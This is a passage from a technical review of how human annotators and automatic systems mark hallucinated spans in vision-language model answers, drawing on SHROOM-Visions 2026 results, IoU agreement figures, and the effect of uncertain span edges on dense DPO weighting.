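| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 26.2% | 9.6% | 5.7% | 9.4 |

GPT-6 found the most errors, but it also tried to correct about five out of six of the responses that the annotators had accepted. An annotator who had to review all its suggestions would waste a lot of time.

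The scores understate the models' ability, because an answer counts only if it matches one annotator's choice of token, and annotators often disagree. Yang and colleagues had four annotators independently correct the same response to each of 21 prompts. Two annotators chose the same first position in 31% of cases, and positions within four tokens of each other in 44%. When they chose the same position, they chose the same replacement 69% of the time. They therefore agreed on both the position and the replacement in about a fifth of cases, not far above GPT-6's 15.8%. The comparison is rough because the prompts were different, but a model that corrected errors as well as a person would still score far below 100%.

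### How far annotators agree on spans

SHROOM-Visions, a 2026 competition in detecting hallucinated spans, provides much more evidence on agreement. *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (Mickus, Savelli and colleagues, 2026) describes its dataset. It has 18,400 responses from five vision-language models and 1,600 with errors planted by people, divided equally among Chinese, English, French and Italian. Three annotators checked each response. They were told to mark the smallest piece of text that would have to change to make the answer correct, which is close to what RLHF-V's annotators rewrote.

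The annotators often disagreed about whether there was anything to mark. Judging by the agreement scores, two annotators agreed on whether a model's response contained a hallucination about 66% of the time in French and 75% in Chinese, compared with 50% if they had guessed.

For the spans themselves, Mickus and colleagues used intersection over union (IoU). If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of characters that two annotators marked,

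$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If one annotator marks "cat" in the bakery description and another marks "a cat", the spans share three of five characters, so their IoU is 0.6. If the second annotator instead marks "a cat sits in the window", the IoU drops to 0.125. The average IoU between two annotators ranged from 0.35 in English to 0.43 in Italian and Chinese.

In one French example, a model answered that a black sheep was grazing with its head down. One annotator marked four phrases, another marked two longer stretches and the third marked the entire answer.

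*Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions* (Ehsan, Penttilä and colleagues, 2026) counted characters instead of averaging over responses, which gives long marks more influence. Of the characters marked by anyone, 80 to 86% were marked by only one of the three annotators. Some annotators extended their marks to true details next to a false one. Others marked correct statements that were hard to verify from the picture, such as where a photograph was taken.

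Agreement was higher on the planted errors than on the models' own. A planted error is usually one clear mistake, whereas a model may build several sentences on a false premise, so it is unclear where the error ends. M-HalDetect's figure of about 80% agreement per word includes all the true words that both annotators left unmarked, which makes it seem much better than these results.

By contrast, Wu and colleagues found that their workers agreed fairly well on whether a sentence contained a factual error but poorly on exactly where the error began and ended, so they trained their factual reward model on whole sentences. The workers also agreed more about specific errors than about which of two answers was better, which supports the argument in RLHF-V that rankings are ambiguous.

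### How well systems find the spans

Twenty-seven teams entered the competition. *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (Vázquez, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a best average IoU of 0.51, measured against every character that at least one annotator had marked. The best average correlation between a system's confidence in each character and the share of annotators who marked it was 0.58.

A response with no human marks gets an IoU of 1 if the system also marks nothing, so a baseline that never marks anything scores between 0.16 and 0.26, depending on the language. Scores are much lower on responses that contain hallucinations. Abebe and Moslem (2026), in *SpanCalib-VLM*, report an IoU of 0.39 on English validation data, with 0.91 on clean responses and 0.20 on hallucinated ones. The system in Kulakov, Solikhov and Bondarenko's *Sckwoky at SHROOM-Visions* (2026) scored about 0.3 on hallucinated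 English responses.

Kulakov and colleagues also tested how much their detector used the image. On one English development set, its overall IoU was 0.42 with the right image, 0.30 with no image and 0.18 with the wrong one. Marking nothing would have scored 0.21, so the detector could find some hallucinations from the wording alone, but most of its improvement over that baseline depended on the image.

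The system from Ehsan and colleagues came first in three of the four languages. Five vision-language models mark each response, and the system keeps the characters that at least two of them flag. It was best at finding misread text and wrong counts, but weaker on invented objects and false descriptions, which make up over 80% of the errors.

When more of the five models flagged a character, more of the three annotators tended to mark it too. On average, 0.11 annotators marked a character that no model flagged, and 2.07 marked one that all five flagged. An automatic pipeline could therefore estimate which errors people would agree on, even if it can't find exactly where they start and end.

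### Uncertain edges in a weighted loss

Ordinary DPO doesn't use span boundaries, so disagreement about where a span starts or ends affects it only when annotators also write different corrections. Dense DPO is more sensitive to this disagreement because it gives corrected tokens five times the weight.

In the bakery description, with one token per word, if the annotator changes only "Two bicycles lean" and "cat", then "cat" gets 12% of the weight in the original response. The other five words of "a cat sits in the window" together get another 12%. If another annotator rewrites the whole clause as "the window displays a cake" and all of it counts as corrected, the weight on "cat" falls to 8% and the weight on the five harmless words rises to 40%. Much of the training would then go toward teaching the model to prefer "displays" to "sits".

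A wide span does less harm if the annotator leaves the extra words unchanged, because much of their extra weight cancels. This doesn't happen in FDPO, which trains on marks alone. If someone marks the whole clause as inaccurate, FDPO makes "sits in the window" less likely along with "cat".

In a small dataset with one annotator per response, an annotator who always rewrites whole clauses would teach the model to prefer certain phrasing, and the extra weight would strengthen that preference.

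One remedy would be to scale each token's weight with agreement among annotators, for example from 1 for a token that nobody marked, through about 2.3 for a single mark, to 5 for a token that all three marked. Using three annotators would triple the annotation work, although agreement among several models might be a substitute that takes less work. None of these studies trained a model on the same corrections with different span edges, so the size of the problem is unknown.

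onPanda's records avoid half of it, because a correction has a starting point but no end. A loss could compare just the rejected token with its replacement after the same preceding text. It would still depend on where the annotator chose to step in. Someone who replaces "a" with "the" to steer the model away from "a cat" has marked a harmless word as the error.
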